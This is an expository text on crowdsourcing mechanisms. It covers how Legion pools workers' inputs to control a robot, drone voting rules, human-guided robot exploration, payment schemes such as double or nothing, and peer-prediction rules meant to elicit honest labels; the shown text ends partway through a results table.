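A moving robot needs continuous commands, so a system that controls one can't wait for everyone to vote, as a labeling system can. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) describes Legion, a system that lets several paid workers operate one computer together. A user draws a box around part of the screen, writes a short description of the job and offers a price. Mechanical Turk workers then watch a live video of that area and press keys or click the mouse. Legion combines their input into a single stream of commands, so the software behaves as if one person were using it.

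Lasecki and colleagues compared five ways of combining or replacing inputs, which they call mediators:

- Solo gives control to a single worker.
- Mob passes on every worker's input as it arrives.
- Vote collects the workers' latest inputs each second and carries out the one with the most weighted support.
- Active gives control to one worker at random and replaces that worker after five rounds without input.
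- Leader gives control to the worker with the highest weight and chooses again each round.

Vote and Leader both raise the weight of workers who agree with the crowd. After each round, the new weight is

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × agreement

where α is a number below 1 that sets how much the past counts. For Vote, agreement is the combined weight of the workers who chose the same action, divided by the number of voters. For Leader, it is a similarity score:

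agreement = (a · c) / (|a| × |c|)

Here, a is the list of shares of the worker's inputs that went to each action, and c is the same list for the whole crowd. The score is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the worker and the crowd have no actions in common. Suppose 70% of the crowd's key presses are "forward", 20% are "right" and 10% are "left". A worker who presses only "forward" scores 0.95, one who presses only "right" scores 0.27, and one who presses only "left" scores 0.14.

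In the main test, workers had to drive a small wheeled robot around some obstacles and into a tea kettle a few feet away. The robot drifted to the left when told to go straight, which made the task harder. Each trial began once at least three workers were available. Between 1 and 14 people took part in a trial, with an average of 3.1 voting per round. If the crowd finished the task, each worker got 5 cents, plus up to 10 cents more depending on agreement with the crowd and the time taken. Lasecki and colleagues ran ten trials with each mediator and stopped any that lasted more than ten minutes.

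They then had workers copy a handwritten table from a photograph into an online spreadsheet, again running ten trials per mediator but leaving out Solo and Mob.

| Mediator | Robot trials completed | Average time with the robot | Spreadsheet trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56 seconds | – |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 206 seconds | – |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232 seconds | 0 of 10 |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 166 seconds | 9 of 10 |
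| Leader | 10 of 10 | 102 seconds | 9 of 10 |

For comparison, three local students drove the same route in 46 seconds on average. Successful Solo runs were quick, but workers who didn't finish soon tended to disconnect, and nobody took over from them.

Vote did badly because sensible commands chosen by majority don't always add up to a sensible plan. If half the crowd wants to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the robot may turn back and forth and run into it. Voting works even less well on a spreadsheet, where one worker may start with the first row and another with the first column. With every key and mouse position available, two people seldom do the same thing in the same second.

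Active and Leader both put one worker in control and replace workers, but Active chooses the worker at random and Leader chooses by agreement, so comparing them shows how much the agreement weights contributed. Both completed every robot trial. Leader was faster with the robot by a statistically significant margin, though times varied a great deal. With the spreadsheet, Leader took 78 seconds and Active took 100, a difference that could easily be chance. A random choice of driver was therefore enough for reliability, as long as someone else could take over, and choosing by agreement mainly saved time. Two years later, *Crowdsourcing for Deployable Intelligent Systems* (Lasecki, 2013) still called selecting leaders by similarity the most effective method, with each leader typically in charge for less than a second.

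The trials are better evidence about mistakes, delays and people leaving than about sabotage, because workers were paid only if the task succeeded and so had little reason to wreck it. A saboteur could also behave well until they had enough weight to take sole control of the keyboard, which they would then keep until the next round.

### A drone that follows the crowd

A later study at the University of Southampton found that Leader was often a poor choice for flying a drone. Salisbury (2018), in *Crowd Robotics*, had Mechanical Turk workers steer a simulated quadcopter with four arrow keys. In one scenario, they flew it through thirteen rings laid out in a figure of eight, and in the other, down a corridor where walls suddenly appeared. The study ran each pooling rule ten times in each scenario, with 4 to 13 active workers per run. Workers got paid as long as they voted, regardless of the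 quality of their votes.

Salisbury compared Mob and Leader with two new rules. Real-Time Majority takes each worker's latest vote from the past two seconds, weights it by that worker's past agreement with the crowd, and recalculates the winner whenever a new vote comes in. Legion's version of voting had picked a winner only at the end of each second.

Real-Time Borda adapts the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank the candidates, who earn points according to rank. People flying a drone can't rank options every second, so the system infers a ranking from each key press. "Forward" gives three points to moving forward, two to staying put and one to moving backward. It also gives two points to not turning and one each to turning left and right. The system holds separate elections for movement and turning and carries out the two winning actions together.

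On the figure of eight, Real-Time Borda was the fastest, taking 1.8 seconds less than Leader to get from one ring to the next, but both strayed about 39 centimetres from the ideal path on average. Real-Time Majority stayed 10 centimetres closer to the path than Leader did, and Mob stayed 15 centimetres closer. When a wall appeared, the drone changed course after 1.2 seconds with Real-Time Borda and 1.6 seconds with Mob. Leader depended on whoever was in control, and the drone received no commands for 12.5 seconds of every minute.

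Some of Real-Time Borda's speed probably came from letting the drone move and turn at the same time, rather than from how it counts votes. Under the other rules, which didn't allow this, the drone spent nearly half its time turning on the spot. Salisbury's formula for Real-Time Borda also contains no reliability weights, so the rule's good results aren't evidence for weighting by agreement. Mob's precision is even less reassuring, because Salisbury detected no malicious workers, and under Mob a single person who presses the wrong key fast enough can take the drone off course.

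The two studies disagree about Leader, possibly because their tasks differ. In flight, each key press is a small correction that the next one can reverse, so the crowd's errors tend to average out. Typing a number into a spreadsheet takes a sequence of key presses that belong together, which a single person in control can finish.

### When the crowd is wrong together

Weighting workers by agreement, like taking a simple majority, treats a correct minority as unreliable. Suppose the longer of two chatbot replies is better in 80% of pairs. Four workers always choose the longer reply without reading, while a fifth reads both and always chooses correctly. The majority is then right 80% of the time, so the fifth worker agrees with it only 80% of the time, while the other four always do. Any rule that weights workers by agreement will therefore discount the only one who could correct the others'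 mistakes.

Dawid and Skene's error rates can correct a worker who says "abusive" too often, but they don't help here because these workers' mistakes depend on the length of the reply, which the method doesn't use. More generally, Passonneau and Carpenter point out that people who share a bias agree more often than they are right. For example, two workers who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly.

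Gold questions can show that the fifth worker is the reliable one if the requester knows what to test for. If the shorter reply is better in ten of twenty gold pairs, the workers who go by length will get ten right, and the fifth worker, who reads the replies, will get all twenty. If the gold pairs resemble the ordinary ones, the workers who go by length will get about sixteen right and may well pass.

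A good worker may also disagree with everybody else only briefly, for example by being the first to notice a new wall in front of the drone. A high α protects that worker's influence, because one round of disagreement hardly changes a long record of agreement. But it also lets a worker who has stopped paying attention keep their influence for longer.

If agreement affects pay as well as influence, the worker who reads has a reason to stop reading. If a bonus is proportional to agreement, as part of Legion's was, the fifth worker loses a fifth of it by reading and could recover that fifth by picking the longer reply. Lasecki and colleagues saw something similar in early versions of Legion, which showed workers the command the crowd had chosen. Workers quickly learned to copy it to raise their agreement scores, and their input was poor. The final version showed only whether the last command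 came from the worker or from the crowd. This made copying harder but confused people, and several wrote to say that they had followed the instructions and the robot wasn't obeying them.

Copying is harmless if workers have someone worth copying. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that the user could operate the software while the crowd follows along, with the user's weight set so high that the user is always the leader. Workers would then earn the most by imitating the user, and could take over when the user stepped away.

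### Labels that guide a search but don't define its goal

Another way to tolerate bad inputs is to limit what they can affect. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) do this for robots that learn by trial and error. In their method, Human Guided Exploration, people's answers influence where a robot explores next, but the robot doesn't learn to maximise their approval.

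The requester specifies the goal separately, for instance as a picture of a kitchen with certain doors open. Participants see two situations that the robot has already reached and click on the one that looks closer to the goal, or on "I don't know". From these comparisons, a program learns to estimate the distance f from any situation to the goal. The robot then picks a situation to return to, with probability proportional to exp(−α × f), and tries random movements from there. The larger α is, the more the robot relies on the crowd. If it has reached two situations with estimated distances of 1 and 2, it picks the closer one 50% of the time when α is 0, 73% when α is 1, and more than 99% when α is 5.

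The robot learns its skills from its own recordings. If it tried to open the microwave and opened a cabinet instead, the recording is still a correct example of how to open the cabinet. The training program labels it that way and adds it to the examples from which the robot learns to reach any situation on request. This step doesn't use the crowd's answers, so a wrong answer can waste the robot's time by sending it to an unpromising place, but it can't teach the robot that the wrong place is the goal.

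In the more usual approach, the robot learns to maximise its score from a reward model. Wrong answers can then create false peaks in that score, where the robot gets stuck. Torne and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated tasks with computer-generated answers. In a maze, for example, robots trained with their method ended up 0.8 units from the goal on average, compared with 18.5 units for robots trained with a reward model. When the researchers added random errors to the answers in a simpler navigation task, the robot took longer but still reached the goal.

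Torne and colleagues also tried the method with a real crowd. The 109 participants, in 13 countries, were unpaid acquaintances of the research team. They gave 2,678 answers about a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. Participants took less than two minutes on average to give 30 answers. The robot learned better from this crowd than from computer-generated answers or from 1,670 answers given by four people. Torne and colleagues infer that a wider variety of people at least does no harm. But the larger crowd also gave 60% more answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

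Tests on physical robots were much smaller. One robot learned to pick up and place objects from about 130 answers, and another learned to draw the letter U from 150. MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* attributes these results to the 109 participants, but according to the paper, each robot had a single annotator.

The experiments tested random errors and friendly volunteers, but a coordinated group could do more harm. If all the participants rank the more promising of two situations as worse, and the estimated distances differ by one unit, a robot with α set to 5 will return to the promising one less than 1% of the time. Without the crowd, it would return there half the time. The robot should still get there eventually, since every situation keeps some chance of selection, but this could take months on a physical robot. A lower α limits the damage but also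 makes good answers less useful.

The method also needs a goal that someone can specify without the crowd, as a requester can by photographing an open microwave. When a developer asks people which of two chatbot replies is better, their answers are the only definition of "better" used in training, so a wrong answer changes the goal itself.

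## Paying for accuracy when some answers are known

Policing and pooling deal with careless answers after workers have given them, but a requester can also use pay to encourage careful answers from the start. The effort condition suggests that the simplest way, raising everyone's pay, shouldn't work. If workers are paid the same whether or not they are careful, higher pay gives them a reason to do more tasks but not to do them better.

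*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) reports that higher pay led workers in a 2009 study by Mason and Watts to complete more tasks but not to do each one better, and that several other studies also found no gain in quality. Ho and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk and did find a gain. They explain the difference by arguing that flat pay is usually more conditional than it looks.

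### What an extra dollar buys

Ho and colleagues paid 1,000 workers a base of 50 cents to find the spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had inserted 20 mistakes into each article, so they knew the right answers. After accepting the job, about a third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus. Another third learned that they would all get an extra dollar, and the rest learned that they would get the dollar if they found 75% of the mistakes other workers found. Half of each group also learned that they would earn the base payment if they found a single mistake, which practically guaranteed them the 50 cents because the first mistake came before line 3.

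Among workers without the guarantee, the accuracy bonus and the unconditional dollar each raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. The guarantee lowered the average by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those who got the unconditional dollar. Ho and colleagues infer that workers usually expect requesters to reject poor work, which would cost them the payment and damage their approval rating. If so, even workers on flat pay can lose money by doing poor work, and a higher wage gives them more to lose. This may also explain the earlier results. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in those studies had less reason to worry about rejection because their tasks were easy or their instructions made it clearer what was acceptable.

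The accuracy bonus was much cheaper than the unconditional one. Slightly under half the workers earned it, so the average payment was 97 cents, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar. Each additional mistake found cost about 36 cents with the accuracy bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one. Either bonus increased the number of mistakes found by only 1.3 out of 20. These experiments also predate language models that can proofread a page in seconds and would earn workers the bonus without their reading the text.

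The size of the bonus matters. In a follow-up with 451 workers, a bonus of 5 cents made little or no difference, while larger ones helped. Each extra dollar of bonus was associated with an average of 1.4 more mistakes found. Ho and colleagues think the small bonus explains why an earlier study by Shaw and others, which offered 3 cents on top of 30, found so little effect. A very small bonus can even make performance worse. When Gneezy and Rustichini gave college students questions from IQ tests, students who got a very small sum per correct answer did worse than students who got no bonus.

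### Work that more effort doesn't improve

Ho and colleagues tried the dollar bonus on three other tasks. In one, workers judged whether the two pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those who could earn the bonus by getting 80% right did better than everyone else, including workers who got a flat $1.50. It made no difference whether workers knew about the flat $1.50 from the start or learned of the extra dollar only after accepting the job, so gratitude for a surprise probably doesn't explain the better work.

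The bonus had no clear effect on the other two tasks. Workers who copied out handwritten text were already 95.2% accurate without it, which left little to improve. Workers who transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents were only 75.4% accurate, but they did no better with a bonus, whether they needed 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right to earn it. They were probably already making out as many words as they could.

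The effort condition accounts for both results. If care hardly raises the chance of a right answer, p − g is close to zero and no affordable bonus makes care worthwhile. Ho and colleagues suggest that the requester first run a small pilot at flat pay to test whether workers who spend longer do better. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more picture pairs judged correctly, but time and quality were unrelated in the two transcription tasks. The test isn't conclusive, since slower workers may just be more conscientious, and four tasks are a small sample.

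Whether extra effort changes a worker's preference between chatbot replies could depend on what is being compared. Checking a factual claim takes time and can change which reply the worker prefers, but spending another five minutes on two equally good poems may change nothing.

### Double or nothing

An ordinary accuracy bonus also encourages guessing. A worker who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by picking one, and the requester can't tell the guess from a considered answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) adds an "I'm not sure" option and a payment rule that makes it worth using.

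The requester first chooses a threshold T, the lowest confidence at which an answer is welcome. The pay then depends on the gold questions hidden in the job:

pay = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × m_1 × m_2 × … × m_G

G is the number of gold questions. For each gold question, the multiplier m is 1/T if the worker answers correctly, 1 if the worker skips it and 0 if the worker answers incorrectly. With three gold questions, T = 0.5, a minimum reward of zero and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. A single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

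Suppose a worker is asked to choose a dog's breed from four options, and the threshold T is 0.5. If she is 80% confident in her best guess, answering multiplies her reward by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. Skipping multiplies it by 1, so she should answer. If she is only 40% confident, answering multiplies it by 0.8 on average, so she should skip. In general, answering multiplies the reward by p/T on average, which is more than 1 only when her confidence p is higher than T. Since she doesn't know which questions are gold, she has to treat every question as if it counted.

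With two options, a worker always believes her preferred answer is at least 50% likely to be right, so T = 0.5 would never give her a reason to skip. The requester needs a higher threshold, such as 0.75, at which each right answer raises the reward by a third.

Other rules also reward honest skipping. For example, the requester could split the maximum payment equally among the gold questions, then pay the full share for a right answer, a fraction T of it for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. But Shah and Zhou prove that only the multiplying rule also satisfies a condition they call "no free lunch", which requires that a worker who answers at least one gold question and gets every answer wrong receives the minimum payment. The proof assumes that each question has one right answer, that workers know how confident they are and want the highest average pay, and that their chances of being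 right on different questions are independent.

The argument is short. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must be indifferent between answering and skipping, since this is where the best choice changes. For any gold question, with the results on the others held fixed, this means

T × pay(right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skip)

If the minimum pay is zero, a worker who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest earns nothing under the no-free-lunch condition. The right-hand side of the equation is then zero for any one of the skipped questions. Pay can't be negative, so pay(right) and pay(wrong) must both be zero too. Repeating this step for the other skipped questions shows that one wrong answer reduces the worker's pay to zero, however many others are right. Because pay(wrong) is zero, a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip to satisfy the equation.

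The rule also pays spammers very little. With three gold questions, two options per question and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses at random earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under the adding rule. Someone who skips everything still earns money, and earns more when T is higher (10 cents at T = 0.5 and 34 cents at T = 0.75). Shah and Zhou prove that a requester can't cut the payment for skipping everything to the minimum without spoiling the incentive. If it were zero, a worker who knew none of the answers would have nothing to lose by guessing.

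Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers could not skip questions and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, while another 35 could skip and were paid under the multiplying rule. A third group of 35 could also say how sure they were, which the rule factored into their pay. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, usually at the same or lower total cost.

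That comparison favors the groups that could skip, since people who can skip will leave out the hard questions. A fairer test is whether the final labels improve when the requester pools several workers' answers. In the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou took majority votes of 3 to 11 workers. The groups that could skip produced fewer wrong labels in most cases, and in many cases at most half as many.

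These results are stronger evidence for letting workers skip questions than for the double-or-nothing payment rule. The experiment introduced both together, so permission to say "I'm not sure" could have produced some or all of the gain. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, and they doubt that moderate changes to the amounts would have altered the results much, because nobody fully understands a payment rule after a few minutes. They expect their proof to matter more when a platform uses the rule long enough for workers to look for ways around it.

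### The worker's share of the risk

The rule heavily penalizes good workers for an occasional mistake. Someone who answers every question and is right 90% of the time earns nothing in 27% of jobs with three gold questions, and in 65% of jobs with ten. Under the adding rule, the same worker would earn nothing in only 0.1% of jobs with three gold questions.

Shah and Zhou reply that these jobs take a few minutes and pay a few tens of cents, and that people do tens or hundreds of them a day, so luck soon evens out. This is a fair point about full-time workers. In the 80-cent example, the 90%-accurate worker averages 58 cents a job, and over 100 jobs luck would typically move that average by less than 4 cents. But an equally accurate worker who does only two jobs has a 7% chance of earning nothing.

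Workers who dislike risk will also skip more questions than the requester wants. Suppose a worker values money by its square root, so that 80 cents is worth only 1.4 times as much to her as 40. If she has reached 40 cents with one gold question left, answering is worthwhile only if she is more than 71% confident, although the requester set T at 50%. Shah and Zhou extend their results to workers with such preferences, but a requester would presumably need to know them to set the right payments.

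Mistakes by the requester don't even out. If one gold answer is wrong, every careful worker who answers that question correctly loses the entire reward, and anyone who does many jobs containing it loses every time. A worker can still reach a pass mark of eight out of ten despite one bad gold question, but double or nothing allows no misses. A decent minimum payment reduces the harm, and Shah and Zhou paid a small fixed amount in their experiments and applied the multiplying rule to a bonus on top.

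### Paying for attention to preference labels

Double or nothing makes little sense for most preference labels. If careful workers match the expert only 63% of the time, as in the earlier examples, then with just three gold questions per job they would lose their reward in three jobs out of four.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues look for gentler contracts, using the principal–agent model, which economists use to study how to pay people whose effort is hidden. The principal is the requester and the agent is the worker, who again attends to only a fraction of the labels, here called η. The requester can't see η. It sees only whether each of n checked labels passes, for instance by matching an expert's choice, and the chance of passing is

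(1 + c × η)/2

c measures how informative a check is. It is 0.8 if fully attentive workers match the expert 90% of the time, and 0.26 if they match 63% of the time. Half of c equals p − g in the effort condition.

Liu and colleagues compare two contracts. One pays a bonus to workers who pass a test, as in their work on golden questions. The other, a linear contract, raises pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. For each contract, they calculate the requester's loss, which is how much worse off the requester is than if it could observe η and pay for attention directly.

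To see where the loss comes from, suppose a job has 100 labels, careful work costs the worker 4 cents a label, and the worker won't take the job for less than $10 on average. Under a linear contract, full attention is worthwhile only if passing every check pays at least 2 × $4/c more than passing none.

| | Clear pairs (c = 0.8) | Close calls (c = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in pay between passing all checks and none | $10.00 | $30.80 |
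| Average earned from checks by a fully attentive worker | $9.00 | $19.40 |
| Base pay that brings the average to $10 | $1.00 | −$9.40 |
| Typical swing in pay from luck, with 10 checks | $0.95 | $4.70 |

For close calls, the worker would have to hand over $9.40 before starting. Crowdsourcing marketplaces don't allow this, so the requester has to pay $19.40 for a $10 job or accept less attention from the worker.

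If workers cared only about their average pay and the requester could set any base payment, even a negative one, a linear contract would cause no loss, however few labels the requester checked. In the main model of Liu and colleagues, the loss comes from workers' dislike of risk. A fully attentive worker whose pay swings by $4.70 through luck will want extra pay to accept that risk. Checking 100 labels instead of 10 reduces the swing to about $1.50. The extra pay that workers want grows roughly with the square of the swing, so it falls to a tenth.

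This is why the loss under a linear contract shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a pass-or-fail bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), the same slow rate as with golden questions. Liu and colleagues prove both rates, and also that no contract can improve on 1/n. These rates describe what happens as the number of checks grows large, so they don't show which contract is cheaper for a requester who can afford only ten checks.

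The proofs also assume that workers can adjust their attention by tiny amounts and that the requester knows enough about their costs and tastes to predict how they will respond. The first assumption matters because, if workers could choose only among a few levels of effort, the loss from a pass-or-fail bonus would shrink exponentially, as Frick and others showed in 2023. Liu and colleagues plausibly argue that attention comes in degrees.

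They use real data only to estimate c. From four preference datasets, they estimated how often people would agree about each pair, and so how informative an expert's check would be. Expert checks are least informative when most pairs are close calls, as in the PKU dataset. Liu and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative: showing workers some pairs twice to see whether they make the same choice. If fully attentive workers repeat their choice 95% of the time, c is 0.9. For a worker who attends to nine labels in ten, each repeated pair then provides about 33 times as much information, by Liu and colleagues' measure, as an expert check with c = 0.26.

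Liu and colleagues combined their estimates with assumed formulas for the cost of attention, the value of good labels and the dislike of risk. Repeated pairs usually led to smaller losses than expert checks, especially on PKU. These results follow from the model and don't show how people would behave under such a contract.

Some workers will probably respond to a bonus for consistency by following a fixed rule, such as always picking the longer reply. In the model, inattentive workers choose at random, but workers who follow this rule would repeat every choice and earn more than a careful worker who sometimes changes their mind. Swapping the two replies' positions the second time would catch people who always click on the left, but not those who go by length.

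### Rules that workers can follow

A payment rule affects workers' behaviour only through what they believe about it, and small differences in wording can affect behaviour more than the money does. In one of their proofreading experiments, Ho and colleagues offered some workers a dollar for finding at least five mistakes and others a dollar for finding at least 25% of the mistakes other workers found. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the second target was also at most five. Yet workers with the percentage target found 1.9 more mistakes on average, a bigger difference than offering the dollar had made in the main experiment.

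Workers with the five-mistake target found about 0.8 fewer mistakes than workers with no bonus. They didn't stop reading earlier, but they may have taken the low target to mean that a quick skim was enough. The workers with no bonus didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have assumed they had to find more. Ho and colleagues see this as a reason to set targets relative to other workers or to hidden gold answers. The advantage of such targets may not last, because people who do the job repeatedly will learn roughly how many mistakes they need to find. A harder target also doesn't always help. Workers who had to find 100% of the mistakes others found did not do significantly better than those with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

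A complicated rule creates the opposite problem, since workers may miss what the requester wants them to understand. Double or nothing takes only a few sentences to explain, but workers still have to work out the best strategy. If the reward grows by a third for each right answer, answering is worthwhile only when they are more than 75% confident. The requester can tell them this, but it helps only if they believe it.

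Researchers seldom report how they explained their bonuses to workers. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Bonuses appear in 52 of the papers, but only 5 of the 97 discuss how the researchers communicated the pay. In one of the five, researchers paid people according to the Brier score, the square of a forecast's error. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the error is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Lower scores are better, and honest forecasts get the best score on average, though few people would guess this from the formula. The researchers explained it in a tutorial and included a question about the reward in the comprehension test.

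Some researchers didn't follow the payment rule they had announced. In one study, they told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone the $2. Participants who find out may take the next requester's rule less seriously.

The review by Kaur and colleagues can't show how often workers misunderstand their pay, because it analysed what researchers wrote, not what participants knew. Some researchers may have explained their bonuses carefully without reporting it. A requester can check workers' understanding in a pilot study, which Kaur and colleagues recommend for trying out bonus schemes. For double or nothing at T = 0.5, the requester could ask the pilot group whether someone who has reached 40 cents and is 40% sure of the next answer should answer or skip. If many say "answer", the real labels will probably contain the guesses that the rule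 was meant to keep out.

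## Paying for agreement when no answer is known

Double or nothing needs gold questions, and a contract based on expert checks needs an expert. A requester who has neither can still base pay on how different workers' answers to the same item compare. The simplest such scheme is output agreement, which rewards two workers when they give the same answer.

Suppose two workers have to say whether comments are abusive, and half of the comments are. Workers who read carefully are right 80% of the time and err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

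0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68

If agreement pays one unit, honest work earns each rater 0.68 per comment on average. If both raters say "yes" to everything, they each earn 1 per comment without having to read any.

Workers may still answer honestly under this rule, because a worker with an honest partner would earn only 0.5 by always saying "yes". Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to say "yes" to everything, and this pays workers more than honest answers do.

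When most comments have the same correct answer, honesty isn't even an equilibrium. If 90% of the comments are harmless, an honest partner says "no" 74% of the time, so a worker who always says "no" earns 0.74 on average, while one who reads the comments and answers honestly earns 0.68. Even a worker who has read a comment and thinks it abusive earns more by saying "no", since the partner will say "no" with probability 62%.

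Simple agreement schemes have nevertheless worked well in practice. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen try to explain why, using as their example the ESP Game, in which two strangers score by describing a picture with the same word.

### Subtracting the agreement that costs nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct the flaw by using several tasks at once. Their rule belongs to peer prediction, a family of payment rules that score a person's answer against other people's answers. In its simplest form, it uses one comment that both workers labelled, a second that only the first worker labelled and a third that only the second worker labelled:

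pay = agreement on the shared comment − agreement between the answers to the two different comments

Each term is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Two honest workers match on 68% of shared comments. They match 50% of the time by chance on different comments, so each earns 0.18 on average. If workers always say "yes", both terms are 1 and they earn nothing.

| What the two workers do | Match on shared comments | Match on different comments | Output agreement pays | Corrected rule pays |
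|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both read and answer honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Both toss coins | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| One reads, the other always says "yes" | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both read and report the opposite | 68% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.18 |

For workers with accuracies p and q, and a share y of items whose true answer is "yes", the average pay is

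2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × y × (1 − y)

(The last lines of Dasgupta and Ghosh's derivation drop the factor of 2, which changes the amounts but not the argument.) If only 10% of comments are abusive, honest work earns 0.065, about a third as much as before, but still more than always saying "no", which earns nothing. Under the formula, a careful worker's pay also depends on the partner. If half the crowd clicks at random, the reward for reading balanced comments carefully halves for everyone, to an average of 0.09.

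Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. If each task also has some chance, however small, of reaching a trustworthy worker who always tries, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the requester doesn't know who that worker is.

The rule is expensive. If reading a comment takes effort worth 4 cents to the worker, the unit has to be worth more than 4/0.18 = 22 cents. Because the payment for a single comment can be −1 unit, the requester also has to add one unit to each payment to avoid negative payments. A careful worker then averages 26 cents a comment, and a worker who always says "yes" averages 22. If the requester instead checked one answer in ten against gold questions, a careful worker would need an average of only about 11 cents, though the requester would also have to pay the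 expert.

Over ten comments, a worker who always answers "yes" will, by luck, earn more than a careful worker nearly a quarter of the time, even if both have honest partners.

### Bayesian truth serum

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's "peer prediction" method (2005) needs only one task, but the requester has to know in advance how likely people are to see each answer. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays best under rules of this type.

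Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids the need for advance knowledge by asking each person two things: their own answer, and what share of people they think will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose people predict, on average, that 20% will answer "yes" and 80% "no", but 30% actually answer "yes". Then "yes" scores log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and "no" scores log(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. A separate part of the payment rewards accurate predictions.

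Honest answers earn more because people tend to treat their own view as evidence about other people's. Someone who has done something usually thinks it is more common than others do, and so expects the crowd to underestimate how common it is. The method works even for questions that have no right answer, which makes it attractive for collecting opinions. But Dasgupta and Ghosh object that its guarantee requires very many people to answer each question, whereas a requester typically buys only a few labels per item. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer.

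### When the guarantees fail

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs each worker to do several tasks of the same kind. Suppose the shared comment comes from a quiet forum where 90% of comments are harmless, but the requester takes the two different comments from a forum where only 50% are harmless. Honest workers still earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Someone who says "no" to everything from the quiet forum earns more, 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, because the subtracted 0.50 is based on comments from the other forum.

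Both that rule and truth serum also assume that people judge independently, so their answers match only because of the item itself. That assumption is a serious problem for preference labels. Suppose two workers always pick the longer of two chatbot replies, and the requester shows each pair in random order. Their answers match on every shared pair and half the time on different pairs, so each worker earns 0.50, nearly three times what honest readers with 80% accuracy earn.

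The workers don't even need to coordinate. If the longer reply is better in 80% of pairs, a lone worker who goes by length does as well as a careful reader, provided the partner's mistakes are unrelated to length. The subtraction removes the reward for ignoring the item, but it still rewards agreement based on any feature both workers can see, not only quality. Shnayder and Parkes call such features low-information signals in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, where they studied coordination on them in simulations using three million grades that online students gave one another.

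Talking to other workers makes this easier. A post on a workers' forum could suggest saying "yes" whenever a comment has an even number of words, which would also earn 0.50. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that workers don't know who their partners are, but secrecy doesn't help if any partner may have read the same post. Two friends could take turns reading and copy each other's answers. The requester would get labels that are 80% right, but would pay twice for one opinion. Workers who hand the job to the same language model will also tend to match, which is why *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies how to adapt peer prediction to AI-written answers.

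Most of the proofs also assume that workers care only about their average pay. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) propose a stronger requirement, that for any given amount of pay, honest work must give a worker at least as good a chance of earning that much or more as any other strategy. Honesty would then be the best choice for anyone who prefers more money to less, however much they dislike risk. Zhang and colleagues find that no existing rule meets this requirement without strong assumptions, and they offer a new rule for questions with two possible answers.

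### Trick or treat

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran a controlled experiment to find out which equilibrium people choose. They told Mechanical Turk workers a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child gets either M&M's or gummy bears, and the chance of M&M's is 20% at house A and 70% at house B. Each child looks at the sweet in secret and tells a clown what it was, and the clown pays each child according to everybody's claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check.

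1,988 workers played, most of them in fixed groups of three or four, for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each received $1 plus their average reward per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50. The researchers used four versions of a rule by Jurca and Faltings, all of which had honesty as an equilibrium. The rule scores a report against one or more other reports on the same item and doesn't subtract agreement on different tasks.

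| Version | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on honesty | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | 5% at most | All claimed M&M's in about 46% of games by the end |
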